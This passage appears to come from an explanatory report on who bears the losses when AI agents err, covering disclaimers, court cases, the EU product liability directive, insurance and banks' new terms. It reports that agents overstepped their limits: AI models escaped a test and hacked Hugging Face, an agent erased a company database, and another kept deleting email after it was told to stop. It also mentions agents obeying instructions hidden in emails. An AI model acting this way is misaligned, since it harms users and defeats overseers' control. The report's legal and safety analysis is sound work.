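People can accept terms without reading them. American courts generally ask whether the notice of the terms was easy to see and whether the user did something that clearly showed agreement. Ticking a box marked "I agree to the terms" beside a link to them usually meets both requirements. So the cap can bind all 10,000 users of the bill-paying agent, even if only 10 or 20 opened the terms.

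A badly designed page can make terms unenforceable. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), a website put its notice in tiny grey print near a large "continue" button. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration clause because users could easily miss the notice and the page did not tell them that clicking "continue" meant accepting the terms. The same court held in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) that a phone company could not bind an existing customer to new terms just by posting them on its website. Several AI companies rewrote their terms to cover agents in the autumn of 2026, and a user who received no notice of the change could argue that the older terms still apply.

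A company also has to show the court the term it relies on. Air Canada failed to do this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, probably the best-known case about a chatbot's mistake. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

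The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada in February 2024. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that its conditions of carriage protected it, but did not supply a copy of the relevant part. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. That reasoning weakens the position of a provider that relies on a disclaimer telling users to verify everything the agent says, although the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

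An agent can click "I agree" for its user. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 American states have adopted, recognises contracts made by software even if no person knew of the particular deal. If the bill-paying agent signs up to a plumber's payment site, the user may have accepted that site's terms without seeing the page.

### People who never agreed

Many disclaimers fail on the second question because the injured person never agreed to them. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over the conduct of a man who was stalking her (*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, her complaint alleges that ChatGPT let him produce long, authoritative-looking documents about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts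 and was reviewing the filing. She still has to prove that OpenAI owed her a duty and caused the harm, but the terms the man accepted when he signed up cannot waive her claims.

There is good reason to treat non-users differently from users. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who does not know that AI is involved in their treatment. The driver has some control over the risk and benefits from taking it, while the patient may have no chance to avoid it.

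*Mobley v. Workday* suggests that a supplier of AI agents can face claims from people who deal only with its customers. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates by age, among other things. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case continue, reasoning that if employers had handed the job of rejecting applicants to Workday's software, Workday could count as their agent under discrimination law. The ruling did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

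California sued OpenAI on the public's behalf in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

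The suit mainly claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by deceiving people about its safety practices, and that the company is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it unreasonably endangers rights the whole public shares. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the complaint describes more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing and alleges that the company ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

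California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000, but one violation for each of a million misled users would come to $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The company also said it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

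The state never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so an arbitration clause or a $100 liability cap doesn't protect the company here. No court has yet ruled on whether the conduct was unlawful. Public nuisance claims can be hard to win against companies whose products caused harm indirectly.

### A warning that worked against a stranger

A disclaimer can sometimes help a defendant against a person who never accepted it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

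In May 2025 a Georgia trial court gave OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the undisputed facts allow only one outcome. OpenAI's warnings affected how Riehl understood the text. They did not waive Walters's rights, and the ruling did not depend on a waiver. Riehl had seen general notices that ChatGPT could be wrong and a message during the conversation that it could not open the link he gave it. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact.

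OpenAI also won on other grounds. Walters had not shown that the company was careless, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Although this is the leading case for warnings, the court also gave weight to evidence that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce errors.

This reasoning is hard to apply to agents. Defamation depends on what a reader believes, and a warning can change that. But if the bill-paying agent sends $480 to the wrong account, the money moves whatever anyone believes. The defense would also be weaker for an agent that emailed a false accusation to a stranger than it was for ChatGPT's answer to Riehl, unless the email itself included the warning.

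### Which losses a contract can exclude

If the claimant did accept the terms, the result depends largely on whether the claimant is a business. Courts usually enforce caps and exclusions between businesses, reasoning that both sides can negotiate, insure themselves or buy elsewhere. The accounting firm that lost $60,000 of a client's money would therefore probably recover no more than its $6,000 cap.

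However, California's Civil Code forbids contracts that excuse a party from its own fraud or wilful injury. The state's supreme court applied this rule in April 2025 in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*. New England Country Foods alleged that VanLaw, its manufacturer, had tried to copy its barbecue sauce and take over its main customer. Their contract ruled out claims for lost profits. The court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though businesses may still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. Under this rule, a supplier whose contract caps damages would keep that cap if its AI agent misread an invoice, but might lose it if the supplier secretly switched off a customer's payment checks.

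German courts review standard terms for fairness even in contracts between businesses, and they generally refuse to let a supplier exclude liability for gross negligence or undermine its central obligations. An American supplier's standard liability cap may therefore be enforceable in Texas but not in Germany.

Consumers get more protection, especially in Europe. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including ones that exclude liability for death or injury, or that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the seller fails to perform. The United Kingdom's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, and a trader cannot exclude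 these rights. An "as is" clause for a $10-a-month bill-paying app would therefore have little effect against a British consumer.

American consumers depend more on the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. Courts usually look for unfairness both in how the parties reached the contract, such as a take-it-or-leave-it form with hidden terms, and in the terms themselves. The Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law of nearly every state, presumes that a limit on damages for injuries from consumer goods is unconscionable, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses. A user who lost $2,550 could argue that the $100 cap is unconscionable, but the argument might well fail.

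Many such users will never get a ruling. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers had complained about a $30.22 tax on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against class-action waivers in cases like theirs. An arbitration clause with a class waiver can therefore leave each of 14 users to pursue $300 alone, even if a court would not enforce the provider's cap.

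### Undoing an error

Section 10(2) of UETA is a mandatory rule that could matter a great deal for agents. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system can undo the transaction if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To do so, they must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from it.

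For example, a customer wants one mug but types "100" into a shop's ordering agent, which places the order immediately. Under section 10(2), the customer can cancel if they report the error and send the mugs back. If the agent had shown "100 mugs, $2,500. Confirm?" and the customer had clicked yes, they could not cancel under that section. A clause making all orders final would not change either result, because the parties cannot vary this part of the act by agreement.

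Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the rule lets customers reverse a shopping agent's own mistakes if its provider built no way to correct them, despite any disclaimer. This broad reading would be a strong reason to add a review step. However, the act refers to "an error made by the individual", and the user makes no error when the bill-paying agent misses a decimal point. It is also unclear whether a user whose agent pays a company is dealing with another person's automated system or using their own. Stern and Greenwood call the implications "complex and largely untested".

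The rule also reverses a transaction rather than making the provider pay damages. It can help with unwanted mugs, but it is much less useful when the money has gone to a thief.

Another part of section 10 protects people who follow an agreed guardrail when the other side skips it. Suppose a user and a company agree that any payment above $400 needs a confirmation code. The company's system skips the code and accepts a mistaken payment of $8,400. If checking the code would have revealed the mistake, the user can undo the payment.

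If neither rule fits, the ordinary law of mistake may apply. Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. She may be able to escape the booking if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and materially harmed her, she did not bear the risk of it, and either the hotel had reason to know of it or enforcing the booking would be unconscionable. A note telling the French hotel that she was coming for a conference in Texas would help her. She could have a harder time escaping the booking if a disclaimer put the risk of the agent's mistakes on her.

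US law also has separate protections for unauthorised bank transfers, which no terms of service can remove.

### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised it in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). American courts often follow Restatements, although these are not legislation.

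Under this Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The official commentary adds that a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger must do so, rather than leave a significant part of it in place and warn about it. The 1965 Restatement let sellers assume that people would read and heed a warning. The newer rule is more realistic, given how few people open a licence agreement.

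For an agent, the question is whether the missing guardrail could reasonably have been built. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours when a Cursor agent erased the PocketOS database through another route that had no delay. Delaying deletions on both routes looks like a feasible alternative design, and telling customers to be careful with access tokens seems a poor substitute for it.

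If a risk remains after reasonable design, failing to warn about it can itself make a product defective. A provider that cannot make its agent read every scanned invoice correctly therefore needs to warn users that the agent may misread decimal points. The Restatement would not enforce a clause that disclaims liability for injuries caused by a defective new product.

A product liability claim over an agent faces two obstacles. First, the Restatement is written mainly for physical goods, so a claimant has to persuade the court that software counts as a product. Second, under the economic loss rule, product liability covers injury and damage to other property, but generally not financial loss alone. Contract and consumer law would therefore still govern the $300 lost in an average wrong payment. Disclaimers are strongest against this kind of loss, which is also the harm the bill-paying agent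 causes most often.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* weakened the first obstacle. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She alleged, among other things, that the app was defectively designed and lacked proper age checks. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. It treated the app as a product for her claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. The case went ahead even though the app displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the design was defective.

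OpenAI has relied on its terms more directly in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to Adam's misuse of the product. It pointed to terms that require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using the product for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. It also cited its limitation of liability and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

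That answer states OpenAI's position, not a court's finding. The limitation of liability is probably its weakest part, since courts are reluctant to enforce such clauses when someone has died, and California law generally lets minors cancel contracts. The ban on misuse may be a stronger defense, because a defendant can argue that the user's own conduct caused the harm. But a company that expects people to break a rule, and can detect them doing it, will have trouble arguing that the misuse was unforeseeable.

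The state of Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, also includes product liability claims. They make up two of its ten counts, and negligence claims make up another two, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. If courts widely accept that AI systems are products, providers will gain less from disclaimers about physical harm and more from fixing the design.

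### The EU's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines "product" to include software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products first supplied from that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

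Article 15 bans any contract term that limits or excludes this liability towards the injured person, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a claim the directive covers. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. The provider of the bill-paying agent, for example, could seek reimbursement from the model developer under their contract. The directive's preamble also states that a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, which is close to the Restatement's position.

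The ban is strong but covers a limited set of harms. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What a defective agent does | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Sends $480 to the wrong account | No, because the loss is only money |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
| Deletes a rental firm's bookings | No, because the firm is a business and the data are professional |
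| Turns off the heating, so that pipes burst in a home | Yes, as property damage |
| Forwards a medical letter to a stranger | Only if it causes medically recognised psychological harm |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion about money. A company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand will be liable for injuries and lost private data, but not for purely financial losses. So this directive would not require the bill-paying agent's provider to change its refund policy, though the provider would still have to satisfy the rules on unfair terms.

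Where the directive does apply, several of its rules favour the claimant. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company does not comply. It will also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The company can rebut these presumptions but needs records to do so, which makes the agent's log valuable to both sides. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability, even if the defective agent was obeying a malicious email. The injured person's own fault may reduce that liability, so a user who approved a clearly labelled deletion could receive less compensation.

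Companies also remain responsible, for as long as they control the software, for defects caused by their updates or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. They may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Language model providers will surely try to use this defence, since nobody can predict everything a model will do. But the general danger can be well known even when a particular mistake is unpredictable, as with prompt injection.

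The main uncertainty now is timing. In August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished writing the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve more with drafts, and five with no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that the law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

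Delay in putting an EU directive into national law matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If an agent deletes an Austrian's photographs in January, the victim might have to rely on the old law, even though a German could use the new one. Austrian courts would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows, and the victim might have a claim against the state for the delay.

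National versions will also differ a little. Finland's draft omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and several other countries keep it (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). The European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025. As of October 2026, members of the European Parliament were split over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

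### The defence that the AI acted by itself

In Air Canada's case, the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline's argument is more tempting for companies that deploy agents.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

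AB 316 creates no new liability. The claimant still has to prove every element of the case, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was partly at fault. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the provider cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided to do it, but it can argue that the customer gave the agent an administrator's password against clear instructions.

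The word "used" extends the rule to deployers and individuals. If the man whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list had been sued in California, his defense could not have been that the agent did it by itself. He could have argued that he had no reason to expect it, which might have been a good argument in August 2026 because he had only asked to move up the list. That argument gets weaker with each published incident of the same kind.

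A user's permission may also fail to protect an agent's provider against a platform's legal claims. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity, an AI company, to stop its Comet browser agent from entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The judge found that Amazon was likely to show that the agent had its users' permission but lacked Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily paused the order later that month. The ruling was preliminary and did not test a disclaimer, but it is one of the few decisions about an agent's actions rather than a chatbot's words, and it treats the provider as responsible for what the agent accesses.

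### Guardrails as evidence

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. An American judge, Learned Hand, put the idea as a formula in 1947. A precaution is reasonable to expect if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For the bill-paying agent, the automatic check and the questions to users cut the monthly loss from $30,000 to $8,400, a saving of $21,600. If they cost $6,000 a month to run, leaving them out would be hard to defend. A further control that cost $10,000 a month and halved the remaining $8,400 loss would save only $4,200, and the formula would not require it. The economic loss rule would often block a negligence claim over these particular sums, but the comparison works in the same way when an agent damages property or injures someone.

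Courts rarely have such exact figures. They also look at what other companies do, though common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand's court still held the owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A provider therefore cannot safely assume that a warning is enough just because its competitors use nothing more.

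A guardrail can also hurt the company that built it, because it shows that the company knew about the danger and had a way to reduce it. California uses this argument in its complaint, which, as Smalley reports, accuses OpenAI of putting safeguards in its public models while deliberately omitting or removing them during experiments and training. In *Raine*, the parents later added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on self-harm before their son's death. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff describes his own suit and treats the removal of measures the company had once thought essential as evidence of a defective design.

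Promising protection can also create liability. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a company that takes on the job of protecting someone can be liable for doing it carelessly, typically if this increased the risk or the person relied on it. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes such a claim alongside ones for defective design and failure to warn. If the bill-paying agent's provider advertises that it checks every payment, users stop reading their bank alerts, and the check then goes down for a week without anyone telling them, the provider may be worse off than if it had promised nothing. In Europe, a company that sells a filter as a safety product faces a similar risk, because the directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

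The law limits this effect so that companies are not punished for improving their products. American federal courts generally do not admit a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or its maker careless, though they may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the company denies it. This rule would probably cover Railway's decision to extend its 48-hour delay after the PocketOS deletion, but it would not cover the delay that already existed on its dashboard. The EU directive similarly provides that a product is not defective merely because a better version comes out later.

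It is still sensible for a company to include guardrails. Without them, it has no evidence of care to offer, and a claimant can point to a competitor's design to prove that a safer one was feasible. The danger comes from advertising guardrails without maintaining them, or removing them without a good reason.

A claimant may also obtain the provider's test results, such as a count of the wrong payments that get past its checks. Suppose the provider found 28 a month. If its records show that it then compared the cost of further controls and chose among them, they would support its claim to have taken reasonable care, but if they show that it only rewrote the disclaimer, they would support the claimant.

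## Who bears the loss that remains

With every control in place, the bill-paying agent still costs its users an estimated $4,200 a month. Who bears that loss affects whether anyone keeps paying for the controls.

### The cheapest preventer

One economic test puts a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" and developed the idea in articles from 1961 onwards and in his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He aimed to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, which means accepting some accidents that would cost too much to prevent.

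Under Learned Hand's negligence formula, a judge compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Under Calabresi's test, the court only has to choose the party best placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party then pays for the losses whether or not it was careful, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no judge would think of. This is an advantage with AI agents, because few judges could say how sensitive a payment check should be.

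The cheapest preventer depends on what went wrong, even for a single agent:

| Cause of the loss | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| The agent misses a decimal point on a scanned bill | The provider, by checking amounts |
| The model obeys instructions hidden in emails | The model developer, by training, and the provider, by limiting access |
| The agent empties the account in one night | The bank, with a spending cap, or the provider |
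| The user approves $480 after seeing that the plumber quoted $180 | The user |
| The user connects an account that holds a house deposit | The user, if the provider has explained the risk |

Several parties can often help prevent a loss. The provider, the bank and the user could each have stopped the $480 payment, and putting the whole loss on one of them gives the others less reason to prevent such payments. The $4,200 estimate depends on users refusing most of the wrong payments they are asked about.

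Calabresi also counted the harm of concentrating a loss on one person. A $2,550 loss can leave a family unable to pay the rent, while the same sum spread over 10,000 users is 26 cents each. The provider could refund the whole $4,200 by adding 42 cents to its $10 monthly fee. It may therefore be the right party to bear the losses from some errors it cannot prevent.

### What a disclaimer saves the provider

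Suppose the controls cost $10,000 a month and reduce monthly losses from $30,000 to $4,200. A provider that bears all the losses will install them, because doing so lowers its total cost from $30,000 to $14,200. A provider with a fully effective disclaimer pays for none of the losses, so it saves $10,000 by leaving the controls out, while its users lose an extra $25,800.

Partial liability can lead to the same decision. The table assumes that every wrong payment is for $300.

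| Who pays | Provider's cost without controls | Provider's cost with controls | Cheaper for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider pays every loss | $30,000 | $14,200 | Install them |
| The users pay every loss | $0 | $10,000 | Leave them out |
| The provider pays up to $100 per loss | $10,000 | $11,400 | Leave them out |
| The provider pays in full, but only 30 percent of users claim | $9,000 | $11,260 | Leave them out |

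With a $100 liability cap, the provider pays users $10,000 a month and still has no financial reason to install the controls. The cap would have to exceed about $116 to change that. If the provider owes full refunds, it has a financial reason to install the controls only if at least 39 percent of the affected users claim their refunds. An arbitration clause or a tedious refund form can reduce claims and so weaken the provider's incentive, even if the terms require it to pay.

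The history of cash machines offers some evidence for this effect. *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), by the security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, reports that American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could often insist that their systems were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, which Anderson and Moore attributed to carelessness among staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. The two countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove the cause.

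### Whether customers would leave

The disclaimer could become unprofitable if customers left. If 1,000 users paying $10 a month left, the provider would lose as much as the $10,000 a month it saved on controls. A regulator's fine of $1 million would also outweigh the saving, but only if the chance of paying it were above 1 percent each month.

Customers cannot easily reject an agent for lacking a safeguard when they cannot see that it is missing. The controls cost $1 per user and save each user an average of $2.58 a month, so informed users would choose an $11 agent with good controls over a $10 agent without them. But the two agents look much alike. Most users of either will see no wrong payment for years, and 25 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had no published results from internal safety tests.

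Customers can see a refund promise more easily than a safeguard. Refunding every wrong payment would cost the provider with controls $4,200 a month and the provider without them $30,000, so a customer who knows nothing about payment checks can learn something from which company is willing to make the promise. This works only if the promise is binding and easy to claim on, because otherwise a careless provider can make it too.

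### When users have nothing to lose

Full refunds create what economists call moral hazard, because people take less care when somebody else pays for their losses. A user who will get the money back may approve every request without reading it, or connect an account with far more money than the agent needs.

Whether the controls save the provider money depends on how many flagged payments users catch. If users catch only as many as the people in Yan's experiment did, and somebody recovers a quarter of the rest, the monthly loss is about $12,800. Adding $10,000 for the controls brings the total to $22,800, which is less than the $30,000 the provider would refund without them. If users approve everything and somebody still recovers a quarter, the loss is $22,500 and the total is $32,500, so the provider would do better to drop the controls and refund the $30,000.

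Users who expect refunds are unlikely to stop taking care altogether, because they would still lose time and may worry about a bounced rent payment while they wait. American credit card holders owe at most $50 for unauthorised use under federal law, and often nothing under the card networks' policies, yet most still keep their cards safe.

The provider can also leave users with a small part of the loss. Withholding the first $25 of each refund gives a user a reason to check the $480, but is too little to make them miss rent. The provider could deduct the $25 only when the user approved the action after a clear, specific warning, and refund other losses in full.

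Britain has used a similar compromise for payment fraud since October 2024. Banks and other payment firms must reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so both have a reason to stop the fraud. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and customers who were grossly negligent can lose their claim unless they were vulnerable. The scheme covers only fraud, so it would not help a user whose agent misread a bill.

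### A provider that cannot pay

A liability rule has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt before paying. Suppose the bill-paying agent's provider has $500,000 and faces a one-in-1,000 chance each month of a fault that misdirects $5 million. The expected harm is $5,000 a month, but the provider can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $500 a month. It would not spend $2,000 a month to prevent the fault, although its users would benefit if it did.

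The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article. One remedy is to require insurance, as most places do for drivers. Another is to make a richer party liable too, such as the model developer or the bank, provided that party has some way to prevent the harm.

### Insurance

The provider gains little by insuring against the $4,200, which it can expect every month and pay from its revenue. It needs insurance for the $5 million fault. An insurer that charges one and a half times the expected loss would charge $7,500 a month to cover that fault. If the bank connection stopped all payments once they reached $500,000 in a day, the expected loss from the fault would fall from $5,000 a month to $500 and the premium to $750, saving the provider $6,750 a month.

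A company's existing insurance may not cover losses caused by its agent. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. These policies mostly cover injury, physical damage and offences such as defamation, so a misdirected payment would usually fall outside them anyway. Professional liability insurance, which covers faulty services, is a better fit, but the American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for professional liability and other policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A provider with that exclusion could be uninsured for almost everything its agent does.

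Insurers have good reason to be nervous about covering AI agents. They can cover 1,000 shops against fire because the shops rarely burn down on the same day. But if 1,000 providers build agents on the same language model, one bad update to that model could produce 1,000 claims at once. Insurers also have little history from which to estimate how often agents fail.

Some companies sell policies written for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. A buyer needs to check how the policy defines "worse than expected". If the bill-paying agent made one wrong payment in 2,000 when the insurer assessed it and still does a year later, the policy might not pay for the 100 errors a month,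 because the agent's performance has not deteriorated.

Insurers that write these policies generally want to examine the system first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, publishes AIUC-1, a standard for agents with requirements in areas including security, safety, reliability and accountability. An agent must pass an outside audit and repeated technical tests to hold the certificate. The company links the certificate to insurance, which gives the provider a financial reason to fix the problems found in testing. A customer still needs to know which tools and permissions the agent had during the tests, because testing an agent that can only read email reveals little about one that can pay bills.

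Cyber insurance offers a precedent. Many insurers ask applicants about backups and two-step logins, and may refuse cover without them. But insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less to improve safety than theory suggests. An insurer can protect itself more cheaply by raising the price or excluding the risk.

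### How the banks responded to outside agents

In the autumn of 2026, several large American banks blocked the AI agents that customers had let into their accounts, wrote terms that made customers bear the losses, or did both.

Meta launched Muse in September. In October, JPMorgan Chase announced on its results call that it would block AI agents from client accounts, citing the risk of thousands of "rogue agents" (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). The bank will keep outside agents off its systems until its own tools to protect customers are ready. Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorised. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

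Citi also stopped outside agents from logging in to accounts or making transactions on its platforms. Its customers can still share some account information through approved data services, which get read-only access. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that by 19 October the largest banks had settled on much the same limit, under which outside agents could see accounts but not move money on their own. With read-only access, the bill-paying agent could still list the user's bills, but the user would have to pay them by hand.

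The Swedish journalist Colliander (2026) recounts in *Bankerna* that JPMorgan changed the terms for its digital services on 27 October. The new terms forbid third parties to log in with a customer's credentials. A customer who lets an outside AI in anyway bears all the risks and losses, including those from unintended actions. In November Citi made customers responsible for the harm even if an AI tool leaks their login details or an attacker hacks the tool. PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

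Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, attracted the most attention. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and may restrict or block some tools. Customers accept these terms by continuing to use the service.

Under Wells Fargo's agreement, an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", and use of agents is "AT YOUR OWN RISK", according to Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). The terms apply to roughly 70 million users of the bank's digital services. Colliander and The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) both cite a Wired report that found customers are liable even when an agent misunderstands them or exceeds its limits, unless consumer protection law provides otherwise. The bank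 accepts no duty to check whether an instruction is within the agent's authority.

Much of this extends an older rule about people. Under the version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May, customers were already responsible for transactions by anyone they had appointed to use the account, "including those you did not want or intend". But the bank's tools provided a guardrail by letting a customer give a relative permission to view an account without the power to move money. An agent that logs in with the customer's password can do whatever the customer can, so the new terms make the customer responsible without an equivalent way to limit the agent's access.

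Wells Fargo also requires customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it if the bank asks. Colliander writes that American Banker, which first reported the rule, thought no other bank had tied liability to such proof. A Wells Fargo spokesperson explained that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it. That is a real problem for the bank, but Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carries on. At least one agent has already kept deleting a safety researcher's email after being told to stop.

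### What Regulation E protects

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, Regulation E, limit how much of this loss American banks can put on consumers. If a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the customer generally owes at most $50 if they report it within two business days, and at most $500 if they report it later. If a customer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement, there is no limit on the further losses they can bear.

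A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who writes a PIN on the card keeps the same protection. In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer or that the conditions for making the customer pay are met.

The protection covers only unauthorised transfers. Roughly, these are transfers that somebody other than the customer starts without actual authority, and from which the customer gets no benefit. But under the act, if the customer gave someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers count as authorised until the customer notifies the bank that the person no longer has permission. If a man gives his brother a bank card to withdraw $100 and the brother takes $1,000, the man bears the entire loss.

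Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* applies this rule to AI agents. A user who gives an agent a login is responsible for what the agent does with it, even if they didn't intend it, unless the bank had notice of the withdrawal or broke its own security procedures. On that reading, a user who gave the bill-paying agent a banking password would have no claim against the bank for the extra $300 paid to the plumber.

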